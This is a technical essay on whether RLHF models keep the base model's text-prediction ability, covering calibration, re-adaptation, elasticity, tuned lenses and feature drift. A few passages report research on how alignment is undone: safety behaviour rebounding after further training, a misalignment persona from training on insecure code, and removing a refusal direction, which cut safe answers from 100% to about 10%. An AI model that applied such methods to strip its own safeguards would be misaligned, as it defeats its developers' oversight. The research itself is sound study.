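If the reward for an answer is a times the log of its probability under the base model, and the KL penalty has weight β, the optimal trained model is the base model at a temperature of 1/(1 + a/β). When a is 1.5 times β, sampling the trained model at a temperature of 2.5 reverses the change. Rewards for answers to questions may roughly follow this pattern, because correct answers tend to earn more and a calibrated base model gives higher probabilities to answers that are more often correct. No such reward applies to the next word of a news story, so there is no similar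 reason to expect one temperature to repair predictions there.

Kadavath and colleagues called their test a quick experiment and warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature could not fix. That warning matters more now that developers use more reinforcement learning. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), for example, describes an increase in the computation devoted to it.

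### Why good calibration is not good prediction

A model can be perfectly calibrated and still predict badly. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and three people forecast the weather. Ana always gives a 50% chance of rain. Ben gives 90% on half of the days and 10% on the rest, and it rains on 90% of the first group and 10% of the second. Carl sorts the days as Ben does but gives more extreme probabilities.

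| Forecaster | Chance of rain given | Calibrated? | Log-loss | Log-loss at the best temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50% every day | Yes | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Ben | 90% or 10% | Yes | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Carl | 99.6% or 0.4% | No | 0.55 | 0.33 |

A temperature of 2.5 turns Carl's forecasts into Ben's. Ana's forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but no adjustment can improve them because they contain no information about which days will be wet.

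The same distinction applies to language models. Take all the positions in a text where a model gives the same distribution q for the next token, and let π be the distribution of the tokens that actually came next there. The expected log-loss is then

$$L = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, q)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[H(\pi)\big]$$

where H is the entropy, the uncertainty that remains in π. The KL term measures miscalibration and is zero for a calibrated model. The entropy term measures how poorly the model distinguishes one situation from another. A fixed temperature turns each distribution into another and never makes two different ones the same, so it can't change the entropy term. If RLHF made that term larger, no temperature can close that part of the gap.

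Li and colleagues' guessing game suggests that RLHF does more than sharpen the distribution. Their RLHF models were hardly more certain than base models on human text, so a temperature of 2.5 would probably flatten the predictions too much and raise the log-loss on a news story. To measure how much lost predictive ability a change in temperature can recover, one could find the best temperature for an RLHF model on half of a set of documents and test it on the other half. No such result seems to have been published for ordinary text.

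Multiple-choice tests can also miss large changes in a model's text. In Shi and colleagues' experiments without rehearsal, the assistants' median answer length on an instruction-following benchmark fell from 190 words to 20. Their accuracy on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU fell by only 0.4 points, because the test compared the probabilities of the answer options and required no written answer.

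Earlier evidence on GPT-4 has the same limitation. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that when GPT-4 gave its answers an average probability of 0.96, they were right 93% of the time, compared with 55% for GPT-3.5 at a similar probability. The test used medical exam questions, and the paper describes calibration on longer text as an open problem. It also compared two different models, so it can't show what RLHF changed in either.

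### Newer attempts to restore the probabilities

*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) distinguishes calibration on the next token from calibration on the meaning of an answer, which several wordings may share. According to the paper, pretrained models are fairly well calibrated on both, but reinforcement learning can disrupt both.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) tests question answering in the base model Mistral-7B, a version with supervised training, and a version with both supervised training and DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. The paper's explanation is that pretraining and supervised training both use log-loss, which is lowest when a model gives the true probabilities, but DPO's loss lacks this property.

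This seems to conflict with *Retaining by Doing*, which found that supervised training causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning does. Both findings can be right if preference training mainly exaggerates probabilities while supervised training weakens the distinctions behind them. Changing the temperature would then undo some of the damage from preference training but little of the damage from supervised training. This is a guess, but the public checkpoints of OLMo 3 could be used to test it.

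A single temperature also has limits when a task requires probabilities a model does not already have. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) tested seven temperatures between 0.5 and 5 on 36 prompts. Adjusting the temperature worked less well than fine-tuning, even when the researchers picked the best value for each prompt afterwards. At a temperature of 5, one model produced almost no valid outputs.

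More flexible corrections may work better, but they are weaker evidence that the ability was already there. *Calibrating Language Models With Adaptive Temperature Scaling* introduces a trained component that predicts a separate temperature for each token. This component may learn things that the RLHF model had lost. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) fine-tunes the weights instead, on the grounds that a single temperature is insufficient when the type of text changes. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) leaves the weights alone but uses the pretrained model as a guide, so any accurate probabilities it restores may have come from the pretrained model.

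### Memorised passages

Aligned models sometimes reproduce passages memorised from their training text, and Google tests its Gemini models for this. A long word-for-word passage must have been in the weights, so it is good evidence that some pretraining content survives alignment.

Reciting a memorized passage is poor evidence that a network can still predict ordinary text. To recite, it only needs to rank the right token first at each step. It can do that whether it gives the token a probability of 0.5 or 0.99, and even if the relative probabilities of all the other tokens are badly wrong. Predicting a new story requires reasonable probabilities for many possible continuations of a text the network has never seen, which a lookup table could not provide even if it could recite a million passages.

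## What returns after more training on ordinary text

*Re-adaptation*, which means training an RLHF model again on ordinary text, can also teach the model what it has lost, unlike changing the prompt or temperature. With enough text, it would amount to a second pretraining and restore accuracy whether or not any of the old ability had survived. Interpreting a recovery therefore requires knowing how much training it took and how much the same training improves a model that never lost the ability.

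### Re-adaptation in *Predicting vs. Acting*

Li and colleagues further trained the base and RLHF models on the training portion of each of the nine text collections they had tested them on, then measured perplexity again. The RLHF models still had higher perplexity than the base models they came from, even on the chat and instruction data, which is closest to what RLHF models are trained on.

The paper concludes that recovering the lost ability is "at least not *trivial*". A few lines later it calls recovery difficult, a stronger claim that the experiment supports less well. The paper doesn't give the number of training steps, the learning rate or the amount of text, and it shows the results in a chart without exact figures. The team didn't repeat the runs with different random seeds, because of the cost.

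These details could change the interpretation. If each model trained for only a hundred steps, the RLHF models would almost certainly still be behind, because they started behind. If each trained for a hundred thousand steps and the losses had stopped falling, the remaining difference would be much stronger evidence of lasting damage. The learning rate also matters, because a rate that suits a base model with little left to learn may be too low for an RLHF model with more to learn. In Jain and colleagues' counting experiment, the fresh learner reached perfect accuracy with only one of the two rates tried. The missing seeds are probably the least serious problem, because the RLHF models stayed behind across several models and kinds of text.

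### One experiment, two scores

The recovery fraction compares the retrained RLHF model with the original base model. If L stands for log-loss on the test text, it is

$$R = \frac{L_{\mathrm{RLHF}} - L_{\mathrm{after}}}{L_{\mathrm{RLHF}} - L_{\mathrm{base}}}$$

where L_after is the RLHF model's log-loss after re-adaptation. Suppose that the two models start and finish with these losses (all the figures are invented):

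| Model | Before training | After the same training |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 2.00 | 1.95 |
| RLHF | 2.30 | 2.02 |
| Gap | 0.30 | 0.07 |

The RLHF model has improved by 0.28 nats out of a possible 0.30, so R is 93%. But the base model also improved, and the RLHF model is still 0.07 nats behind it, or 23% of the original gap. Someone could cite the 93% recovery as evidence that the ability was latent, or the remaining gap as evidence that RLHF did lasting damage.

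Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. R measures how close the RLHF model has come to what the base model could do, so it is the better score for someone who wants to simulate human writing and has no base model. The gap between equally trained models is better evidence of what RLHF did to the network. The base model improved by 0.05 nats by learning about this particular kind of text, and the RLHF model probably learned about as much. The other 0.23 nats of the RLHF model's 0.28-nat improvement would then be recovery, or 77% of the gap.

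The comparison is most clearly needed when R exceeds 100%. If longer training brought the RLHF model to 1.97 and the base model to 1.90, R would be 110%, even though the RLHF model can't have recovered more than it lost. It would have learned more about the test collection than the original base model had.

Li and colleagues showed that the last gap in the table was above zero for their models. This is evidence against the view that a little training removes all the damage. But it gives almost no indication of how much of the damage is permanent, because the gap would be above zero whether R were 10% or 93%.

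A small remaining gap can also take little training to close. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the base model reached a loss of 1.95 after 20 million tokens and the RLHF model would reach it after 30 million. The RLHF model would do worse at every equal token budget, but it would need only 10 million extra tokens to catch up to that loss, compared with the 15 trillion on which Meta pretrained Llama 3 8B. If its loss instead levelled off at 2.02, more of the same training would not close the gap. The missing step counts matter because a measurement at a single budget can't distinguish these cases. Even with a full curve, separating recovery from relearning would require comparison with an earlier checkpoint of the base model, or training on one kind of text and testing on another.

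### An attempt to turn gpt-oss back into a base model

The best-known re-adaptation is an altered version of gpt-oss-20b that writes like a base model. Jack Morris, a doctoral student at Cornell Tech and a researcher at Meta, published it within two weeks of the original model's release, but not in a research paper. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) had introduced the original and a larger model as reasoning models with downloadable weights, but OpenAI didn't release their base models.

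According to VentureBeat (2025), Morris gave up on prompts after a conversation with John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI. He now thought that if most of the pretrained knowledge was still in the weights, a very small update should restore the old behaviour. He chose to make the update with LoRA adapters. An adapter of rank r replaces the update to an m-by-n matrix with the product of an m-by-r matrix and an r-by-n matrix, so it trains only r(m + n) numbers. For a 2,000-by-2,000 matrix, an adapter of rank 16 trains 64,000 numbers instead of 4 million.

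Morris's model card on Hugging Face, *gpt-oss-20b-base*, lists the settings. He placed rank-16 adapters in the feed-forward parts of three layers (7, 15 and 23), with 60,162,048 trainable parameters in total, or 0.3% of the model's 20,974,919,232. He trained them for 1,500 steps on batches of 16 samples from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages. Each of the 24,000 samples had at most 8,192 tokens, so the total was at most 197 million. The learning rate was 0.000002. He used plain documents after a BOS token, with no chat template, so that the training would bring back old behaviour and teach as little as possible. Training took four days on eight Nvidia H200 chips.

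The samples on the card look like a base model's. Given "What is the capital of France?", the model asks who the president of Peru is and how many ounces are in a pound, as if continuing a list of quiz questions. Given the first line of Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky", it continues almost correctly to the end of the verse, where it writes "outgimbling" for "outgrabe", and then makes up new lines. Morris also tried excerpts from six copyrighted books, and the model reproduced passages from three of them. The FineWeb pages could have contained a few of these passages, but the model is unlikely to have learned passages from three of the six books from only 24,000 web pages, so the text was probably in the weights already.

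After criticism, Morris explained that he had recovered the base model's distribution "with some error", not its weights. The distinction is reasonable because many different settings of the weights can produce nearly the same probabilities. But the size of the error is unknown, and nobody outside OpenAI can measure it. Anyone can compute the numerator of R by scoring gpt-oss-20b and Morris's version on the same documents, but the denominator requires the log-loss of the original base model.

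FineWeb may also be the wrong target. The training pushed the model towards the probabilities of FineWeb pages, and OpenAI's base model may have had quite different ones. VentureBeat mentions critics who suspect that OpenAI trained gpt-oss heavily on synthetic text, which would explain why it is good at mathematics and code and weaker at creative writing. If they are right, Morris's version might be a poor copy of the real base model and still predict web pages better than it did, so a low log-loss on web pages would not show that the training had recovered the base model's distribution.

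One partial check on Morris's version, which doesn't need the base model, is to compare its perplexity on human text with its perplexity on text it wrote itself. According to *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026), pretrained models have about the same perplexity on human dialogue as on their own text, while instruction-tuned models have a very low perplexity on their own text and a markedly higher one on human text. Parity is necessary for an accurate model of human text but not sufficient. Ana, the forecaster who gives a 50% chance of rain every day, would have the same log-loss on weather drawn from her own forecasts as on the real weather. Carl, who is overconfident, has a log-loss of 0.55 on the real weather and 0.03 on weather drawn from his own forecasts. The check would therefore detect overconfidence like Carl's but miss a loss of knowledge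 that left the model's predictions as vague as Ana's.

Repeating the experiment on a model with a public base version would avoid these problems. Morris told VentureBeat that he planned to try the method on instruct models such as Qwen's, some of which have public base versions. No such results seem to have appeared since, so the most striking claim that a little training can turn an assistant back into a base model still rests on sample texts.

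### What a small adapter can hold

The adapter's size limits how much new information it could have added to the model. Marek and colleagues cite an estimate of 2 to 4 bits per parameter, which means the adapter's 60 million parameters can store 15 to 30 megabytes. By the same estimate, the whole model can store 5 to 10 gigabytes, about 350 times as much. An adapter this small can't contain a new copy of what a network learns in pretraining, so nearly all the knowledge about the world in Morris's version must come from the original weights.

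The training text may set an even lower limit on how much new information the adapter contains. Suppose the average page had 1,000 tokens and gpt-oss could compress them to 3 bits each (both figures are invented). The 24,000 pages would then take up 9 megabytes. Anyone with gpt-oss, those 9 megabytes and a short training script could rerun the training and get the same adapter. So the adapter can't contain more than about 9 megabytes of information that wasn't already in the model, whatever its capacity.

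Nine megabytes could hold a million facts at 72 bits each, so the size alone doesn't rule out that the training taught the model some of what RLHF had erased. But the model can only learn facts that appear on the training pages. If RLHF had erased the history of a small town and no page mentioned the town, the training could not restore that history. Style is easier to relearn, because any few thousand pages would teach the model how web pages open, how long their paragraphs are and how often they end with a request for comments. The storage argument is therefore good evidence that knowledge of particular subjects survived, but much weaker evidence about knowledge of how ordinary documents are written, which also accounts for part of the prediction gap.

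Small adapters also seem to be bad at learning arbitrary new material. *Directional Optimization Asymmetry in Transformers* (2025) tested how well models learned arbitrary mappings from one set of strings to another. In one setting, training all the weights of a pretrained GPT-2 left its loss 1.41 nats above the lowest possible value, compared with 2.03 nats for a rank-64 adapter and 4.97 for a rank-8 adapter. In the reverse direction, where five answers were equally correct, the rank-64 adapter was still 3.24 nats above the lowest possible loss, and even a rank of 256 did not solve the problem. So a rank-16 adapter that visibly changes how a model writes has probably redirected something the model had already learned. I would not put much weight on this comparison, though, because web pages, unlike random pairs of strings, have plenty of patterns to exploit.

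### The pull back towards pretraining

Morris's small update may have been enough because further training tends to return an assistant towards its pretrained state. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, call this tendency *elasticity*. A pretrained model tends to keep its original distribution (*resistance*), and the further it has moved from that distribution, the faster it returns when training pushes in the opposite direction (*rebound*).

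Their theory treats a language model as a file compressor that has to handle several collections of text at once. A small amount of new text disturbs how well it compresses the old collections, and the disturbance is inversely proportional to their size:

$$|D_1|\,\Delta_1 \approx |D_2|\,\Delta_2$$

Here |D| is the size of a collection and Δ is how much further the model's distribution has moved from it. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs in series, where the stiffer spring stretches less under the same force. In an invented example where the pretraining text is 10,000 times larger than the alignment data, a disturbance that moved the model's distribution 0.1 nats further from the assistant dialogues would move it only 0.00001 nats further from ordinary text.

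The theorem assumes a compressor fitted to all the collections together, but developers train models on them one after another. RLHF data is a small addition to a huge collection, so by the theorem's reasoning it should hardly have affected the prediction of ordinary text. However, the measured gaps are a few tenths of a nat. The theorem may help explain why alignment is fragile, but it doesn't describe the damage that re-adaptation is supposed to repair.

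To test resistance, the team fine-tuned base models and saved three versions along the way. They then trained later versions on answers written by earlier ones, and earlier versions on answers written by later ones. Training later versions on earlier versions' answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though sometimes by very little (0.1719 against 0.1721 in one case). But the loss also depends on how predictable each version's answers are, and the comparison doesn't separate that effect from resistance.

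To test rebound, Ji and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 positive examples, such as favourable film reviews or safe answers, and then on up to 2,000 negative ones. The scores of models with more positive training fell faster at first, then more slowly. Ji and colleagues interpret the slower phase as a sign that the model was back near its pretrained distribution. But they scored the sentiment and safety of the answers, and a model can become rude or unsafe without getting any better at predicting a news story. They had the base models, so they could have directly measured how far each trained model was from its pretrained distribution.

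Rebound was also stronger in larger models and in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining. The effect of more pretraining may instead come from the sensitivity to weight changes that Springer and colleagues found after long pretraining. A more sensitive network would change more when trained on positive examples and then on negative ones, even if it had no tendency to return to its pretrained state.

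A newer experiment measured the direction of movement against a real base model. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) studied Qwen2.5 instruct models fine-tuned on insecure or secure code. For each, it compared the change Δ in the network's internal values with the difference A between the instruct model and its base, using the cosine of the angle between them:

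$$\cos(\Delta, A) = \frac{\Delta \cdot A}{|\Delta|\,|A|}$$

A cosine of −1 would mean that fine-tuning had moved the model straight towards the base model, while unrelated directions in a space this large would give a cosine near zero. The four fine-tuned instruct models had cosines between about −0.75 and −0.80, whether they were trained on secure or insecure code and whether the training used adapters or changed all the weights. The cosine measures only direction, so the models may have moved a tenth of the way back or nearly all of it. A change in internal values also doesn't guarantee better predictions.

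The result suggests a useful control for re-adaptation. If almost any further training moves an assistant towards its base model, training on answers about code might lower its log-loss on news stories. Code can't teach a model how journalists write, so that improvement would be hard to explain unless the model was recovering something it had already learned. No one seems to have published this measurement.

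### What remains after a reversal

A model that has returned to its original behaviour may still differ internally from the original model. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, trained base models in three stages. The first stage taught a behaviour, such as giving safe answers, the second removed it by training on opposite examples, and the third used the first kind of example again. The third stage started from checkpoints whose scores were as close as possible to the original baseline, so that none had a visible head start. Models that had spent longer in the first stage still relearned the behaviour faster. This held for safety, for the sentiment of film reviews and for the broad misbehaviour that narrow training can cause.

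Their explanation separates how often a model gives aligned answers from how it distributes probability among them. Suppose that training rewards one particular opening for a refusal. A base model refuses a fifth of the time, and a tenth of its refusals start with that opening. After being trained to refuse and then trained not to, it again refuses a fifth of the time, but now six tenths of its refusals start that way (the figures are invented). In the simplest version of their theory, the push from new examples is

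$$F_{\mathrm{drive}} = \sum_i \left(\tilde\pi_i^{+} - \tilde\pi_i^{-}\right) p_i$$

where p is the distribution of openings in the training examples, and π̃⁺ and π̃⁻ are the model's distributions over openings when it goes on to give an aligned or an unaligned answer. If unaligned answers never start with the rewarded opening, the push rises from 0.1 to 0.6. The model learns six times as fast from the same starting score.

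The theory also includes a rebound, which opposes whatever state the model is in:

$$F_{\mathrm{rebound}} = -\pi^{+}\sum_i \left(\tilde\pi_i^{+}\right)^2 + \pi^{-}\sum_i \left(\tilde\pi_i^{-}\right)^2$$

Here π⁺ and π⁻ are the probabilities of an aligned and an unaligned answer. If 90% of answers are aligned and those all open the same way, while the unaligned ones open in ten equally likely ways, the rebound is −0.89. If the aligned answers also open in ten ways, it is only −0.08. In the experiments, models trained on narrower sets of safe answers did lose their safety faster, even when the later training used ordinary instructions unrelated to safety.

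On this account, RLHF's effect on a model's answers should be easy to reverse, because it makes those answers narrow. But the theory covers supervised training over fairly short runs, and Huang and colleagues leave RLHF and DPO to later research. They also measured behaviour in answers, and text prediction scores might change differently.

The three stages resemble pretraining, RLHF and retraining on ordinary text. If the parallel holds, an RLHF model should regain its accuracy on ordinary text faster than a base checkpoint with the same log-loss, because pretraining left traces that the loss doesn't measure. Pretraining is much longer than the first stage in any of these experiments, so its traces should be deeper.

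RLHF would also leave traces, and Morris's model has some. VentureBeat reports that it can still do reasoning tasks in the original chat template, though less well than before. It also sometimes answers like a polite chatbot when the prompt labels the speakers "Human" and "Assistant", but this is weaker evidence, since a base model trained on chat transcripts would do the same. Such traces could explain part of a gap that persists after re-adaptation. The 0.07 nats in the earlier example might come from assistant habits that still interfere with the old predictor, without any of it having been erased.

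### Measuring the cost of a repair

A prompt, a temperature and an adapter are hard to compare, since one consists of words, another is a single number and the third has millions of parameters. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, offer a common unit. They define the complexity of a task T at performance δ as the length of the shortest program that reaches this performance. When the program can use a model with weights θ, the definition becomes

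$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

The program must contain everything it adds to the model, but standard software libraries don't count toward its length. Nobody can compute the minimum length, so the team looked for short programs and treated their lengths as upper limits on it. Some programs contained a compressed prompt, some contained adapter weights, and others contained compressed training examples, which they unpacked and used to train the model.

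Many of these programs were tiny. One of 4,358 bits (545 bytes) brought the base version of Olmo 3 32B to 72.2% on grade-school mathematics, where no unaided base model had scored above 29.6%. Post-trained models needed even shorter programs. The base version of Olmo 3 7B needed about 5 million bits to reach its best score in mathematics, while the post-trained version gained little from anything beyond 10,000 bits. Vergara-Browne and colleagues note that post-training had included the training examples for these tasks, which may explain part of the drop in length.

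Their tasks did not include predicting ordinary text, but the definition can cover it. The score would be the negative log-loss, and the target would be the base model's score. C would then measure how much information someone has to add to an RLHF model to restore the base model's accuracy. For gpt-oss-20b, the possible repairs vary enormously in size. The table leaves out the code, assumes 16 bits for each stored number and 3 bits for each compressed token, and keeps the invented average of 1,000 tokens per web page.

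| What the program contains | Approximate length |
|---|---|
| One temperature | 2 bytes |
| A prompt of 5,000 tokens | 1.9 kilobytes |
| Morris's 24,000 web pages, compressed | 9 megabytes |
| Morris's adapter | 120 megabytes |
| A complete set of base weights | 42 gigabytes |

The length, like the speed of retraining, is hard to interpret without an equally inaccurate base checkpoint for comparison. If the RLHF model needed 10 megabytes to reach the base model's accuracy and the checkpoint needed 5 gigabytes (invented figures), most of the accuracy would have been latent in the RLHF model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues used public models with both base and post-trained versions, and much of their method could be used to measure how much a post-trained model needs to regain the base model's accuracy.

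The measure counts information and ignores computing time, so a program that makes a model write millions of documents and train on them for weeks could still count as short. This is an advantage when asking what the weights contain, because whatever such a program brought out must have come from the model. But the measure could be useless to someone who wants a working simulator.

Finding a long program doesn't rule out a shorter one, which a restricted search can easily miss. For example, when Vergara-Browne and colleagues adapted Olmo 3 7B to mathematics by training only its output layer, they got neither a short program nor a high score, although other methods achieved both. Retraining only the output layer would be a natural test of Li and colleagues' suggestion that the output layers leave information unused, but a failure wouldn't show that the information was lost.

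The last part of a recovery may also take a far larger program than the rest. Olmo 3 32B reached 72.2% with a 545-byte program, but the program that took it to 78.4% was about 275 times as long. The base version of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, reached its best mathematics score only with a program of about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of the model itself. If text prediction behaves the same way, a few kilobytes might close half of the gap while the final hundredths of a nat take gigabytes. Any single figure for the size of the repair would then depend almost entirely on how much of the gap it had to close.

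## What hidden states and weight changes show

Li and colleagues suggested that an RLHF model may still contain the information needed to predict ordinary text, but that its output layers don't use it. Changing the prompt or retraining the model tests this only through its outputs. Anyone who has the weights can also look for the information in the hidden states that each layer passes to the next, or compare the weights before and after training.

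### A new readout for each layer

To test the suggestion directly, one would freeze the RLHF model, run it on human text and train a new *readout* from each layer's hidden states to the next token. One would then do the same with the base model. If h_ℓ is the hidden state at layer ℓ, a simple readout is

$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big)$$

Here norm is the model's own final normalisation, U is the matrix that turns its last hidden state into a score for each token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts only the matrix A and the offset b. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2026), a study of how many layers a model needs to run for a given use, fits readouts of this form. It starts with A as the identity matrix and b as zero, so each hidden state initially passes through unchanged.

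Suppose the test gave these log-losses on human text (the figures are invented):

| Source of the prediction | Base | RLHF | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| New readout, first layer | 4.60 | 4.61 | 0.01 |
| New readout, middle layer | 3.10 | 3.14 | 0.04 |
| New readout, last layer | 1.98 | 2.05 | 0.07 |
| The model's own output | 2.00 | 2.30 | 0.30 |

The small gap at the first layer is uninformative because neither model has done much predicting by then. At the last layer, a new readout would close 77% of the gap between the models, so the RLHF model's hidden states would still contain most of the information needed to recover the missing accuracy.

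Even if the gap at the last layer had stayed near 0.30, the ability to predict ordinary text could still be latent. A readout can only find what the network computes, and the weights may store something that the network no longer computes when it reads a news story.

Nobody seems to have published this test for an RLHF model and its base. The closest comparison is in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), which calls a readout of this kind a *tuned lens*. The paper applied a lens trained on the base model LLaMA 13B to Vicuna 13B, a chat model made from it, and compared the result with a lens trained on Vicuna. It scored both lenses by their KL divergence from Vicuna's final output, so the comparison can show whether the two models encode their predictions in similar ways, but not whether Vicuna's layers contain better predictions of human text than its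 output does.

### How a readout can learn the task itself

A readout trained on human text may learn to predict the text instead of revealing what the model already knew. Hidden states contain much of the information in the preceding text, so a flexible readout with enough training data could itself become a language model. Llama 2 7B has hidden states of 4,096 numbers, so the matrix A would have about 17 million entries. Also training a new output matrix would add 131 million, more than twice the number in the adapter Morris trained for gpt-oss.

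The first control is the readout from the base model, which shows how much any readout gains by learning the test collection. A better control is an earlier checkpoint of the base model with the same log-loss as the RLHF model. If a readout improves that checkpoint's predictions just as much, the improvement doesn't come from anything RLHF hid. Training on recipes and testing on court judgments would also prevent the readout from simply learning a style.

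Limiting the readout's flexibility helps too. *One Size Does Not Fit All* includes a readout that can only rotate the hidden states, which preserves their lengths and the angles between them, and another with a hidden layer of 896 units. If the rotation closed most of the gap, the information must have been in the hidden states in an almost usable form. If only the readout with the hidden layer closed it, that readout may have done much of the predicting itself.

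One can also train a lens without using human text as the target. The original tuned lens learns to match the model's final output, so, as *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) notes, it can't learn information beyond what the model has already computed. A lens trained on the true answers could. The paper used sequences from a hidden Markov model, a random process for which the true next-token probabilities are known. Tuned-lens predictions from intermediate layers were closer to those probabilities than the model's final output was, so the last layers can make a prediction worse.

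The same method would suit an RLHF model. If a lens trained only on the model's own output predicted news stories from layer 25 better than the model itself does, the improvement would be unlikely to have come from the lens. A failure would be much weaker evidence, because the lens is trained to match the RLHF model's output, including its faults.

### Probes for later tokens

Li and colleagues trained linear probes on hidden states to test whether RLHF models "think ahead". They took the states from layer 28 of 32 in Llama 2 7B and its RLHF version, and trained the probes to predict the token one, two or three steps after the next one. They used 100,000 tokens from each of two datasets, the Pile (a pretraining collection) and Anthropic Helpful (conversations).

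Hidden states predicted a model's own future tokens more accurately in the RLHF model than in the base model. The base model's hidden states predicted the RLHF model's text better than the RLHF model's hidden states predicted the base model's text. Li and colleagues suggest that RLHF models may contain a subset of the information in base models.

That would be evidence of loss, but the two cross-model tests used different texts, and RLHF text is easier to predict. Suppose the best possible guess is right 85% of the time on the RLHF model's text and 50% of the time on the base model's (invented figures). If both models' hidden states contained all the information needed to make that guess, the base model's states would score 85% on RLHF text, and the RLHF model's states would score 50% on base text. The RLHF model would seem to be missing information even though it wasn't. It would be fairer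 to compare the two models' states on the same text.

Even that comparison wouldn't settle the question for human text, because the models had generated the target text. The probes also skipped the next token, which is the one log-loss measures. Repeating the experiment on news stories, with the next token as the target, would come close to the readout test.

### Features that base and chat models share

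A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network trained to approximate a hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called *features*, from a dictionary of many thousands. Many features correspond to recognisable things, such as Python programming.

If a dictionary made for a base model also works for its chat version, the two networks probably represent text in similar ways. Researchers have found that such dictionaries often transfer, but they fail on the chat version of the first Gemma 2B, whose weights differ unusually much from its base model's. Even in models where the dictionaries transfer, they fail on extremely large hidden states. These make up fewer than 1% of hidden states, and many of these belong to the BOS token. This may matter for text prediction, because the model can use the BOS token's hidden states when it processes every later token.

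Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, tested how well autoencoders trained on a base model reconstruct the hidden states of its chat version, using six pairs of models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. They trained the autoencoders, which had 65,536 features with 100 active at a time, on pretraining text and measured the share of variation in the hidden states that the autoencoders failed to reconstruct. Switching from pretraining text to chats raised this share by about 5%, while switching from the base model to the chat model added only another 2 to 3%. Qwen2.5 showed almost no deterioration, perhaps because its base models had already trained on many conversations.

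They also ran both models of each pair on the same pretraining text, which is more relevant to the prediction gap. For most tokens, the two hidden states pointed in similar directions, with a cosine of at least 0.9. The cosine was lower for 13.0% of tokens in early layers, 17.1% in middle layers and 12.7% in late layers (medians across the models). Even at a cosine of 0.9, the difference between two vectors of equal length has a fifth of the squared length of either one.

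On the tokens where the states diverged, the dictionary still described the chat model's states fairly well, but different features were active. Galichin and colleagues divided the number of features active in both models by the number active in either, and got ratios from 0.1 to 0.5. Each model had 100 active features, so the two shared about 18 to 67. Some of this turnover may come from weak features moving in and out of the top 100. The team concludes that fine-tuning creates few new features and mostly changes when existing ones are active, which they call *feature drift*.

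Galichin and colleagues examined refusals in Gemma 2 2B in more detail. Earlier research had found a single direction in the hidden states that controls whether a chat model refuses a request. They approximated this direction with the 64 base-model features that responded most strongly to harmful requests in the chat model. Removing the approximation from the hidden states cut the share of safe answers from 100% to about 10%. When they instead chose the 64 features that responded most strongly in the base model, safe answers fell only to about 70%. The two sets had five features in common, so the chat model was refusing with base-model features that had taken on a new role.

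The ability to predict ordinary text can be latent in an RLHF-trained model only if the network still has, in some form, the features that the original model used for prediction. If RLHF had erased everything that distinguished a court judgment from a recipe, a small repair could not bring back the different predictions for each. The features may survive even if a feature dictionary trained on the original model doesn't fit the RLHF-trained one, because the network might represent the same information along rotated directions.

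A model can keep the same dictionary of features and still lose the ability to predict ordinary text, because prediction also depends on when each feature is active, how strongly, and what the later layers do with it. The reconstruction measure can also miss features that matter for log-loss. For example, a feature that marks one newspaper's house style may account for a tiny share of the variation in hidden states and still be important for predicting that newspaper's text. Feature drift on ordinary text could therefore occur whether the predictor is latent or erased.

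### How many weights reinforcement learning changes

If post-training leaves most weights unchanged, we might expect the model to keep most of its ability to predict ordinary text. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) counted how many weights differ between public checkpoints from before and after a training stage. Reinforcement learning, in which they include DPO and similar methods, left 68.5% to 96.0% of the weights unchanged, while supervised training left 6% to 15% unchanged.

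The changes were spread across the layers, and nearly every weight matrix had a similar share of changed weights. Each row of a matrix produces one number of the output, so if 14% of the weights in a row of 4,096 change, about 573 of the weights used to compute that number are different. A large share of unchanged weights therefore doesn't mean that a similar share of the network's computations is unchanged.

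The update to each matrix was also close to *full rank*, meaning that only a sum of many simple pieces could reproduce it exactly. A repair like the one Palit and colleagues made, subtracting the largest piece of an update, is still possible because rank measures the number of pieces, not their sizes.

Much of the sparsity comes from how computers store the weights. Most developers train in bfloat16, a number format with about two to three significant digits. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains that this format rounds away any change smaller than roughly 1/256 of the weight, or about 0.00008 for a weight of 0.02. With the usual optimisers, one step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate. Reinforcement learning becomes unstable at high learning rates, and the highest stable rate in the paper's experiments was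 about 0.000005, so many changes are too small to register.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) confirmed this in *RL's Razor* by repeating their training in a more precise number format. The models performed identically, but the sparsity disappeared. Reinforcement learning still seems to make smaller changes than supervised training. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) used a count designed for bfloat16 and found that 36% to 92% of weights stayed the same after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised training.

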